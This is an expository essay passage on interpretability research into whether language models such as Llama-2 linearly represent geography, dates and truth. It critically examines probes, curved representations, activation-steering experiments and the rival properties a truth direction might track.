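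The geographical check is looser. Karkada and colleagues built a theoretical map of the 48 contiguous US states using only the distances between their centers. They compared its slow waves with the main components of three sets of vectors: their own word embeddings, the outputs of the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They didn't test Llama-2. The patterns look alike, but the researchers judged the resemblance and chose the theoretical map's two parameters by eye. For Gemma 2, they also set aside the largest component, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the others.

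The vectors for the months form a circle. Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about which months occur near each other by setting each month-to-month entry in the table to the value for unrelated words, and embeddings of 1,000 numbers still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and their associations with the months determine where each month belongs. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

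Karkada and colleagues expect the same to be true of geography. If they're right, the map doesn't depend on sentences that mention both Dallas and Austin, because thousands of other words would also help locate each city. That would explain why Barenholtz could remove the directions for country names, or for climate words, from GloVe and still predict latitude from most of what remained.

### A map made from text

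The five-town vectors come only from co-occurrence, but they put the towns in the right order, and a reader with a ruler could recover the towns' positions from them. Whether something is a map doesn't depend on how it was made, so even if word associations explain the probe, critics need a further argument to conclude that there is no map.

The theory also partly answers Gurnee and Tegmark's own objection about country labels. Labels alone put Finland, Italy and Kenya equally far apart, but if associations fade with distance, the learned vectors already place Italy between the other two. Labels and waves can also coexist, and a check on 48 states, each represented by a single point, cannot test for order within a state.

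But the theory weakens the claim that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics". Counts of which words occur near each other are about as superficial as language statistics get, and they are enough to produce both the smooth layout and the linear readout.

Similar patterns turn up in data where nobody suspects a world model. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) discusses species in which neighboring populations have similar gene frequencies. Maps of the principal components of such data show periodic shapes, which researchers can mistake for traces of past migrations. These shapes are good evidence that neighbors resemble each other, but they only weakly support any further conclusion. A species' genes can therefore contain a rough map of where its members live without representing geography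 for any purpose.

Language models also use context, which Karkada and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover. In the static embeddings, "May" sits off the circle of months because the word also expresses possibility or permission. Gemma 2 has the same distortion when the prompt is only the name of the month. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer. Context probably also explains part of Llama-2's advantage over averaged word vectors on ambiguous place names.

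### Decodable along a line, stored along a curve

A property is linearly represented, in the sense used here, if a step of a given size always moves the activation by the same vector, wherever the step starts. Linear decodability requires much less, and the five towns show the difference. Scaled as an embedding would scale them, the two slowest waves give the towns these coordinates:

| Town | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
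|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| C | 0 | −0.80 |
| D | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| E | −0.97 | 0.65 |

The towns lie on a horseshoe. Going from A to B changes the coordinates by (−0.37, −0.90), while going from D to E changes them by (−0.37, 0.90). A probe that uses only the first coordinate gives the same change for both steps. Adding the A-to-B step to D, to move it one town further along, gives (−0.97, −1.15). The probe gives the same output there as at E, but E is at (−0.97, 0.65), and no town lies near the new point.

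Such a curve could exist even though Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes barely outperformed linear ones. On the horseshoe, the first coordinate alone gives an R² of 0.992, so even a perfect nonlinear probe could improve on it by only 0.008.

A curve can also make a probe fail on places left out of the fit. A probe with a constant term, fitted to both coordinates of A, B and C, predicts their positions (2, 1 and 0) exactly, but it puts D at −0.24 instead of −1 and E at 0 instead of −2. The prediction for D goes in the right direction but not far enough, like those for many of the left-out countries on Gurnee and Tegmark's map. So when a latitude probe fails on a continent left out of the fit, as Barenholtz's did, the model might still have a good but curved map. Regional labels would also produce that failure, so the hold-out results are consistent with either explanation.

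Statisticians knew this shape long before language models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analyzed the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives and found two horseshoes, one for each party. They show that a standard scaling method reconstructs a line if all the distances between its points are known exactly, but bends it into a horseshoe if the measure of distance is reliable only for near neighbors and levels off for points far apart. Word associations probably also level off with distance, since a town has little to do with any place that is very far away.

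Researchers have found curved representations in language models too. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list models that arrange numbers in a spiral when adding them, but they count Gurnee and Tegmark's result as evidence for linear representation. That classification is fair if a representation counts as linear whenever a linear probe can measure the property. It is less clear under another criterion in the survey, which requires that adding a fixed vector can change the property. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how language models represent the mean of a bell-shaped distribution, for means from 300 to 700. A probe fitted at one mean worked for nearby means and got worse for those further away, which indicates that the representation is curved.

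### A probe for curves in Llama-2

Modell's Manifold Probe, which fits its target as well as its weights, looks for such curves in Llama-2-7B. Given activations x and years z, it looks for a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimize

Σ(f(z) − wᵀx − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

The last term penalizes functions that bend sharply. The function must also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would give a perfect score. After finding the most predictable function, f₁, the method looks for the next most predictable one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Regressing the activations on each function then gives the vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, which trace a curve through activation space:

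φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

With little penalty on bending, the functions for the five towns would be the waves, and the curve would be the horseshoe. If Llama-2 stored the year along a single direction, independently of everything else, only f₁ would be predictable on new items.

Modell used 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 US places from Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, fitting on half of each set and testing on the other half. For the artworks, f₁ scored about as well as an ordinary year probe. It closely follows the year, which is consistent with both a straight direction and the wave theory, because the theory's slowest wave can be hard to tell from a straight line. But other functions were also predictable. The five rotated functions that roughly separate the decades had R² scores between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test works, about half the score for the year itself.

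For US places, three functions are much more predictable than the rest, whereas a flat map would need only two. The extra functions are good evidence that a single straight direction for time and a flat sheet for space don't fully describe what Llama-2-7B encodes. Labels for decades and states would make the same kinds of function predictable, so the extra functions don't show that the structure is a smooth curve. The method also assumes that date is independent of everything else in the activation, which is false in this dataset. Songs, films and books are spread differently over the decades, so part of the curve may reflect the type of work.

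Modell then prompted the model for the release dates of 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and tried to change its answers. For each target year z from 1950 on, Modell added 100 × φ(z) to the activation of the title's last token at each of the 32 layers in turn, making 2,240 interventions per work. The score was the probability that the model would answer with a year within two years of the target.

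The interventions worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. They lost most of their effect after layer 15 and had none from layer 20 onwards. Their effect also depended heavily on the target year. The model still nearly always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

This causal evidence suggests that the model reads the date from the title's last token in the first half of its layers. The factor of 100 makes the result harder to interpret. The method defines φ(z) as the full displacement for year z, so multiplying it by 100 pushes the activation far beyond where ordinary titles lie. Modell compared the steered answers only with unsteered ones, so the experiment doesn't show that following the curve works better than pushing along a straight line. Modell ran no such experiment for places.

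A direction that decodes a feature well doesn't necessarily have much influence on the model's output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear methods could often recover a word's category from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found had only a weak effect on the words the model produced.

### Linear readouts from random features

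Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a linear probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing about the property being probed. If a network computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth function of that input, much as waves can add up to a straight line.

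They demonstrate this with points in a square. Each point's two coordinates pass through a fixed set of 256 random cosine waves and then a small neural network. A linear probe can recover the coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide, as well as it can from a trained one.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three stricter tests of the representation. One reverses the probe, predicting the activations from the property, to measure how much of their variance the property accounts for. For example, if an activation contains two coordinates and 198 unrelated numbers, all with the same variance, a probe can recover the coordinates perfectly even though they account for only 1% of the activation's variance. Another test checks whether the largest principal components are linear functions of the property. The third fits a probe under one set of conditions and tests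 it under another.

In the simulation, at a width of 1,024, the reverse score was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to output the coordinates, and 0.99 when training also penalized large weights. The forward probe scored 1.00 in all three cases.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six vision transformers on cartoon scenes drawn in an underwater style and a Western style, with people and animals in matching positions. A probe recovered the positions from one of the models, DINOv3-B/16, with an R² of 0.88. An untrained copy reached 0.66 with a well-chosen penalty. The reverse scores were proportionally much further apart, at 0.18 and 0.02. When they fitted a probe to one style and tested it on the other, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. Training had clearly added structure related to position,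 but position didn't account for most of the variance. Probes decoded positions better from larger DINOv3 models, even though position accounted for a smaller share of the variance in those models, so a higher probe score doesn't mean that a property has become more central to a model.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a similar warning about a speech model. A probe identified speakers from the model's representation with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but those scores don't show which of the two shapes the representation more.

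The random-feature argument can't explain the Llama-2 results, however. Random functions of a picture's pixels can preserve the positions of the things in it because the picture already contains those positions, but the name "Oulu" doesn't contain a latitude. Random functions of a name could exploit little beyond its spelling, and probes on Llama-2 locate places far better than Garg's spelling-based predictor, so the difference has to come from something the model learned. The argument does undermine the inference from a good linear probe to a straight direction, since a rich enough representation would allow a linear readout whatever its shape.

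The proposed tests would also be hard to interpret for Llama-2. Even if latitude and longitude were encoded along two perfectly straight directions of average variance, they would account for only 0.05% of the total variance across the smallest model's 4,096 dimensions. Kutluozen and colleagues partly address this by comparing the reverse score with the highest score the representation allows, but they acknowledge that a faithful map on a curved surface would still score poorly. They tested no language models and name the space and time directions as a future target. They predict that directions from representations that fail the tests will work for interventions on familiar inputs but less well on new combinations and conditions.

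## Whether the model uses these directions when it answers

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. In an experiment from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model often picked the wrong value out of about 50 candidates. In those failed trials, a linear probe on the last layer's activations still identified the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

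A critic can also suspect that Llama-2 doesn't use the latitudes and dates it encodes when it answers. Only an intervention can settle whether it does. If the model uses the latitude direction, shifting its representation of a city along that direction by the equivalent of ten degrees should change its statements about the city as if the city were ten degrees farther north or south.

### What a convincing intervention needs

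An intervention is stronger evidence that the model uses these directions when it changes the answer in a specific, predicted way. For example, if replacing Tokyo's coordinates in the activation with those of Buenos Aires makes the model name Argentina as Tokyo's country, damage to the activation is a poor explanation. A drop in accuracy at naming a city's country is weak evidence, because almost any damage could cause it.

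It also needs a control, usually a push of the same size in a direction that shouldn't matter. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that separates one language from another inside a model, uses the edit

h′ = h + αΔd

where h is the activation, d is the direction (a vector of length 1), Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it, and α sets the strength. The control replaces d with a random direction and keeps the length of the push the same. Among activations of 4,096 numbers, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A random push therefore barely touches the property in question.

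An edit can have more effect than a random control and still disrupt answers about other concepts. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, editing along random directions had much less effect than editing along fitted ones in all four models. The most effective edits to Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.56 for changing one concept into another, but they also made 21% of previously correct answers about a third concept wrong.

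Finally, the edited activation should stay in the range that ordinary text produces. Suppose a model arranges the seven days of the week on a circle of radius 1. Tuesday and Friday are three steps apart, or 154 degrees, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the center, far from any day. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with days, months, letters and ages in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. When they steered along a curve fitted to the model's own activations, its answers passed smoothly through the values in between. When they steered along a straight line, the probability jumped between values that aren't neighbors, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any of the values.

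### Space neurons and time neurons

A neuron's reading weights and writing weights are each a list as long as an activation, so one can compare either with a probe direction θ using the cosine of the angle between them, w·θ / (‖w‖‖θ‖). Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons with a high cosine. They then projected the activations for their lists of names onto each neuron's weights and found single neurons that predicted location or date fairly well for every kind of entity in the lists.

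Gurnee and Tegmark count these neurons as "very strong evidence" that Llama-2 uses information about space and time rather than merely containing it. The neurons do give this claim some support, because nobody fitted their weights to coordinates, so the direction can't be an artifact of fitting the probe. But Gurnee and Tegmark used the probe to choose which neurons to examine, out of about 350,000 in the smallest model. A neuron that responded only to European names would also correlate with latitude and longitude.

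To test what the neurons do, Gurnee and Tegmark took neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B (L19.3610), which has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and set the neuron to the same value on every token. Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token gives the decade. They repeated this with different values and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. For the song, the film and the book, adjusting this one neuron could change the model's prediction.

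For comparison, they did the same with neurons 0 to 8 of that layer. This is a reasonable first check but a loose control, because neurons differ in how strongly they affect the residual stream, so holding two of them at the same value may change the activation by different amounts. Three titles is also a very small sample.

L19.3610 may act mainly on the choice of the next digit rather than on the stored date of the work. Modell found that edits to the last token of a title lost most of their influence after layer 15, and this neuron is in layer 19. The experiment also held it fixed on all tokens, including the "19" from which the model predicts the decade.

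In a second experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron at a time to 0 while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles about places, art and entertainment. They recorded where the loss rose most. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so a rise of 2 means this probability fell to about a seventh of its original value. The table summarizes the ten worst-affected passages for each neuron.

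| Neuron set to 0 | Tokens the model then predicted worse | Largest rise in loss | Probability divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 (space) | Climate codes such as "Aw" and "Am" (7 of 10), temperatures, "March" | 2.107 | 8.2 |
| L20.7423 (space) | "Europe" (5 of 10), "Western", "Southern" | 1.971 | 7.2 |
| L18.9387 (time) | First words of album and song titles (9 of 10) | 2.254 | 9.5 |
| L19.3610 (time) | Parts of titles (7 of 10), digits of years | 1.082 | 3.0 |

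The climate codes are the most suggestive result, because a town's latitude is a good guide to whether it has a tropical savanna climate, coded "Aw". The second space neuron looks more like a neuron for Europe than one for a coordinate, since its worst case was the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna. For the titles, knowing the year does narrow down which album a single came from, but most of the passages for L18.9387 concern pop and country music from the early 1990s, so a neuron for that kind of music would produce the same list.

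The ten passages where switching off a neuron hurts prediction most are also weak evidence of its usual role. Gurnee and Tegmark don't report the average effect on text about places or on other text, and they give no matching lists for ordinary neurons. Any neuron that responds mainly to one topic would show a theme in its ten passages. They also didn't fix a space neuron's activation to see whether the model would change where it locates a place, or ask the model about distances. The experiments show that these neurons help Llama-2 predict words about places and music, but not that the model uses coordinates.

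### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

In December 2023, two months after the MIT paper, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to move cities directly. They used GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, two older language models with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. After fitting probes for latitude and longitude, they kept the probe fixed and changed the activation in small steps:

h ← h − ∂L/∂h

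L is the error between the probe's reading and a target location. Each step changes the activation in the direction that reduces L fastest. The target can be the city's true location, which makes the probe's reading more accurate, or another city's location, which moves the reading there.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues moved GPT-Neo's representation of Tokyo towards that of Buenos Aires. They measured the effect with a classifier they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer, rather than with GPT-Neo's own predictions. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the top answer.

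This makes the result much weaker than it sounds. A change made halfway through the network tends to persist in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, so a classifier trained on the last layer could detect the change even if GPT-Neo didn't use it. Still, the effect depended on the kind of change. Sharpening the coordinates of cities in general raised the classifier's accuracy, corrupting them lowered it, and random noise, used as a control, made no difference.

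Chen and colleagues then examined GPT-Neo's next-word predictions. They gave the model a city and its province or state, followed by "is located in the country of", and edited its representation of the last token of the name at layer 12. The table compares 80 editing steps towards the true location with 80 steps away from it. The raw score is the model's score for the correct country before conversion to a probability.

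| Change after 80 steps | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Right country among the top five | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Raw score of the right country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

Sharpening the coordinates produced about 18 more correct answers per 10,000 cities. This gain was statistically significant over 100 repetitions, which means only that it is unlikely to be zero. Corrupting the coordinates reduced accuracy to almost zero, and Chen and colleagues take this as their main evidence that GPT-Neo uses spatial information. They suggest that sharpening helped so little because the model was already near the limit of its ability.

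The collapse is weak evidence because the edit away from the target is much larger than the edit towards it. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the target shrinks the error by a fixed proportion, and each step away enlarges it by the same proportion. If the proportion is 5%, then after 80 steps an error of 5 degrees has either shrunk to 0.08 degrees or grown to nearly 250, which is more than the difference between any two real latitudes. The actual growth depends on the probe and the step size, but pushing an activation away from a target has no natural stopping point, and a long enough push in almost any direction would ruin the answer. Chen and colleagues report a random-noise control for the classifier but not for this test. The edit also provides no prediction of which wrong country the model should name.

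Their explanation for the tiny gain doesn't fit the numbers either. If losing 0.4959 brought the accuracy close to zero, the unedited model was right about only half of the cities, so it had room to improve. If the model worked out the country from the coordinates, accurate coordinates should have helped a lot with the other half. The drop in accuracy shows that later layers still depend on this activation, so the edit didn't come too late. More likely, GPT-Neo predicts the country mostly from something other than the probe's latitude and longitude, such as a label for the country itself. But GPT-Neo is much smaller than any Llama-2 model and may represent geography differently.

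### The distance test

In his reply to Marcus, Ernest Davis proposed a test that doesn't require editing the model's internals. The tester asks the model for the distance between a city that the probe wrongly puts in the Atlantic and a city that it places correctly. If the model uses the probe's positions, its answer should be wrong by a predictable amount. For example, if the probe puts Newark, New Jersey, at 44 degrees north and 52 degrees west, the model should say that Newark is about 2,900 km from Chicago, when the true distance is about 1,100 km. Davis was very confident that the model would not give the larger figure, and argued that anyone who didn't count this as evidence against the model using the map would have to explain why.

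One possible explanation is that the probe misplaces the city and the model does not, as when a least-squares probe averages the locations of two towns with the same name. Another is that the model may have memorized the distance between two well-known cities, so it could answer correctly without using the map it has. Researchers could avoid both problems by shifting the model's representation of a city a known amount along the latitude and longitude directions, then checking whether all the distances it gives for that city change together, including distances to small towns that nobody has written about.

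No published study seems to have run either version on Llama-2. The closest is Heinzerling and Inui's *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), which covers six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked Llama-2-13B about 1,000 well-known people or places, with questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?"

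The study used partial least squares to look for a few directions in the activations that vary together with the model's own answers. The labels were those answers, right or wrong, so the directions predict what the model will say. Seven directions predicted the stated birth years with an R² of 0.91. Elevation was the hardest property to predict, at 0.43, and the other five reached at least 0.79.

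For each property, Heinzerling and Inui then took 100 other people or places and shifted the model's activations for them along one direction at a time, in 80 steps. They kept each shift within the range observed along that direction, which partly addresses the objection about abnormal activations. The table shows some of the answers for Popper, who was born in 1902, and for the German town of Zittau. The size of the shift runs from −1 to 1.

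| Push | Popper's birth year, direction 1 | Popper's birth year, direction 5 | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

For Popper, the rank correlation between the push and the answer is 0.91 along the first direction and 0.98 along the fifth. This is better evidence that the model uses these directions than anything in Gurnee and Tegmark, because the model's own output changes in the predicted order.

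The sizes of the changes are much less orderly. Along the first direction, the model's answer for Popper's birth year drops to 1619 at a push of −0.5, then comes back to 1888 at −0.8. Its answer for Zittau's population goes from that of a small town to nearly that of the world. A rank correlation doesn't capture these sizes, because it only measures whether larger pushes go with larger answers. If Llama-2 has a number line for population, these pushes don't move Zittau along it in even steps.

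This experiment also doesn't test what Davis asks, which is whether the model reasons with the position. The edit changes the answer to a direct question about the property that defined the direction. A model could store "born in 1902" as a fact to repeat, and an edit could alter that fact without affecting anything else. To apply Davis's test to Popper, one would move his birth year to 1929 and ask the model whether he was old enough to vote in 1935.

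### Moving a taxi, a cup and a treasure hunt

A test close to Davis's exists for a model trained on only one city. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of taxi moves through Manhattan, and in 2024 they concluded from the models' mistakes that the models had not recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the most accurate of these models, which had been trained on random walks. They found a direction for each of 4,516 intersections by averaging activations, much as Marks and Tegmark had done for truth.

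They then edited the taxi's encoded position so that it appeared to be next to its destination. If the model uses this position, its next move should be the one that reaches the destination from there. This worked in at least one situation for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. That standard is lenient because one success is enough, but a stricter test gave similar results. They inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

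The model also has a separate representation of the direction to the destination. Removing it made the model bad at reaching distant destinations but left the moves legal, which is hard to explain as general damage. Setting it to a chosen compass direction made the taxi drive that way, with a median deviation of 18 degrees over 12 moves.

This result also weakens Davis's argument. The taxi model made illegal moves on 8.5% of rides in a difficult test, and Beckmann and colleagues trace most of these to moments when the signal for the current intersection weakened and the signal for another interfered. When they strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, most of the probability of an illegal move usually disappeared. A model can therefore have an accurate map and use it, yet still give answers that suggest it has none. But this model was trained only on taxi rides, where there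 is little to learn besides position, so the result does not show whether Llama-2 uses a map in the same way.

Studies of ordinary language models have mostly used invented scenes. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They added a direction for a spatial relation to the activation and asked where the object was. The model's answer matched the added relation in 74.3% of 600 cases. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", and 5% for "behind".

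They added the direction at the last token, just before the model produced its answer, so the edit may have raised the probability of the word "left" without changing the model's representation of where the cup is. Asking where the table is relative to the cup would help to settle this. If the edit changed the representation so that the cup is to the left of the table, the model should now answer that the table is to the right of the cup.

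In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), An, Yang and colleagues intervened earlier in the network. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a starting point and a list of movements, and asked for the final position. Replacing the model's activations with ones from a different route shifted its answers towards that route. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and small in the final layers. Removing the features that responded most to position reduced accuracy by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features had a negligible effect.

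On a task that required tracking which way one is facing, the reported reduction was 29%. That figure means little, because the model had scored at most 28% on the task, close to chance, and probes found almost no trace of the facing direction in its activations. The evidence about position is better, but it concerns coordinates that the model must work out from the prompt, which a model could do without stored knowledge of where real cities are.

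*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) intervened on the small Google model Gemma 2 2B, using prompts about 249 British towns and cities. Each prompt said that a town was some distance "from the city of", from five miles to a thousand, and the model had to name the city. The study replaced parts of the model's computation with those from a prompt that said "near". In the early layers, making this replacement at the end of the number brought the predictions much closer to those for "near", especially for distances of several hundred miles. These preliminary results concern how the model processes a stated distance, since the edit does not change its representation of the town's location.

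### Which way is Toronto from Portland?

A model's mistakes can give clues about what it relies on, even without interventions. In 1978 the psychologists Stevens and Coupe asked people in San Diego to indicate the direction of Reno, Nevada. Most indicated northeast, although Reno lies to the northwest. Nevada is mostly east of California, and people seem to work out the direction between two cities from the positions of their states.

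In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) asked Llama-2-70B 14 questions of this kind, ten times each. In seven of them, the position of the cities' states, countries or continents suggested the wrong direction. Llama-2 answered 7% of those correctly and 89% of the others. (The published overall score is 45%, but the two halves average 48%.) On the misleading questions it usually got the main direction right. For example, Toronto is almost due east of Portland, Oregon, and slightly to the south. The models nearly always placed it to the east but got north and south wrong. All three models in the study, including GPT-4, failed every time on Rome and Philadelphia and on Monaco and Chicago, where the European city is further north.

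Random errors in the model's map are unlikely to explain this pattern. The differences in these questions are often only about two degrees of latitude, less than the typical error of a probe on Llama-2-7B, so a map with random errors would get roughly half of them right. Missing nearly all seven by chance would be about as likely as seven coin tosses all coming up tails, or 1 in 128. The mistakes instead follow the larger regions, as they would if Llama-2 compared Canada with the United States when asked about Toronto and Portland. This supports the critics' suspicion that the model's answers depend heavily on which group a place belongs to.

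These errors don't show that the models have no other spatial knowledge. People make the same mistakes, and few would conclude that people have no sense of where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark's conjectured mesh, with reference points at several scales, could also produce such errors if the coarse scale dominated. Fulman and colleagues report that the models could recite accurate coordinates when asked. GPT-4 even printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto, then gave a direction between them that was inconsistent with those coordinates.

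This evidence is limited because there were only fourteen questions, Llama-2 is weak by current standards, and the questions didn't ask the model to work through the problem in steps. *GPSBench* (2026), a later test of reasoning about coordinates, also prompts for direct answers and acknowledges that this may understate what models can do.

### Making false statements look true

The causal evidence is stronger for truth than for space or time. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two Spanish translations, one labelled "FALSE" and one labelled "TRUE", followed by a new one to label. They then changed the activations over the end of the new statement, which their patching experiment had picked out, adding the truth direction if the statement was false and subtracting it if it was true.

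They scaled each direction so that adding it once would raise the probe's reading for the average false statement to its reading for the average true one. To measure the effect, they took the model's probability for "TRUE" minus its probability for "FALSE" and averaged this difference over many statements. Call the average PD⁻ for false statements, PD⁺ for true ones, and PD* for false statements after the shift. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is then

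NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

Suppose the average is −0.60 for false statements and +0.70 for true ones, a gap of 1.30. If the shift raises the false statements to +0.50, it covers 1.10 of that gap, so the NIE is 1.10/1.30, or 0.85. For the opposite experiment, PD⁻ and PD⁺ swap places. If subtracting the direction lowers the true statements from +0.70 to −0.56, the NIE is 1.26/1.30, or 0.97. A value above 1 means that the shift moved the average past that of the unshifted statements of the other kind.

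The table gives the NIEs for logistic regression and for mass-mean probes, which use the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The first number in each cell is for making false statements look true, and the second is for the reverse.

| Data used to find the direction | 13B, logistic | 13B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic | 70B, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
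| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

A direction computed from sentences about cities can almost completely reverse the 13-billion-parameter model's true and false labels for statements about Spanish vocabulary. The experiment tested a specific prediction against the model's own output, and the Spanish statements had nothing in common with the city sentences except that they were true or false. The geographical work on Llama-2 includes no evidence this strong that the model uses the directions when it answers.

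The probes classify the translations about equally well whichever method produced them, but some have several times as much effect on the 13-billion-parameter model as others. So a direction that is good for reading a property isn't necessarily as good for changing it, though part of the difference in effect may come from the scaling. In the earlier example, the average activations are (2, 0) for true statements and (−2, 0) for false ones. The mass-mean shift is the difference between them, (4, 0), which has a length of 4. The logistic weights (2, −1) give readings of 4 and −4, and a shift of (3.2, −1.6), with a length of about 3.6, closes the gap between those readings. Under this rule, the logistic shift is never longer than the mass-mean shift from the same data, and in 5,120 dimensions it could be far shorter.

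The shifts may also take the activations out of their normal range. A single mass-mean shift equals the distance between the average activations for false and true statements. But Marks and Tegmark added it to every activation in the group, which spans several layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total shift is several times that distance unless later layers cancel some of it.

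Training the probe on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" ones made it better at classifying translations but much worse at changing the 13-billion-parameter model's answers, with the normalized indirect effect (NIE) falling from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it. One possibility is that "larger than" statements differ both in truth and in some second feature that influences the model's answers. Adding "smaller than" statements would cancel the second feature, so the probe would track truth more closely but have less effect on the answers.

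The last row of the table is the most puzzling. Its direction separates likely endings from unlikely ones in text with no factual content, and it is a poor probe for truth. Yet its mass-mean version makes false translations look true about as effectively as most of the truth directions do, with an NIE of 0.70 in the smaller model and 0.68 in the larger. It is clearly weaker at making true ones look false, with NIEs of 0.54 and 0.27.

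Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among these translations. A push that made a statement seem more probable might therefore be enough to make the model write "TRUE". The table doesn't include a push of the same size in a random direction, so the effect could also come partly from the size of the push. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would help separate truth from probability.

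These scores measure only the label the model gives when asked for one. If the model had come to treat "carne" as the Spanish word for "goat", it should also translate it that way on a menu, but Marks and Tegmark didn't test anything like this.

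## Whether the truth direction tracks truth

Pushing Llama-2's activations along the truth direction changes how the model labels Spanish translations, so the direction affects at least some of its answers. It is harder to tell whether the direction represents truth or something that often accompanies it. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but nearly everyone also believes it, anyone can check it, and the words "Paris" and "France" often appear together.

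### What else the probe could be reading

Levinstein and Herrmann listed about a dozen properties that a probe might learn instead of truth, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and can be easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe for any of them would have scored well on the datasets they tested. To tell such a property from truth, one needs statements on which the two disagree:

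| What the direction might track | A statement that would tell it from truth | Actual truth value | The probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common belief | Humans use only a tenth of their brains. | False | True |
| Verifiability | Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday. | Unknown | False either way |
| Close association | The city of Paris is not in France. | False | True |
| Familiar wording | In France the city of Paris is. | True | False |

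Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't rule out the first two, and an appendix adds "statements which educated people believe". They think the model represents close association at an intermediate stage, before truth. But they claim to have ruled out probable text, using the probe they fitted to likely and unlikely endings.

The Caesar example shows why some rivals are hard to exclude. A supervised probe learns to predict the researcher's labels, so the researcher has to know the answers. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this rules out debatable statements, such as "France is hexagonal", and leaves mostly statements that people agree on and can look up. Errors in the labels add to the problem. One of the datasets they used includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is in many textbooks but isn't clearly true. If enough of the labels are like that, a probe for "found in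 textbooks" will predict them better than a probe for truth.

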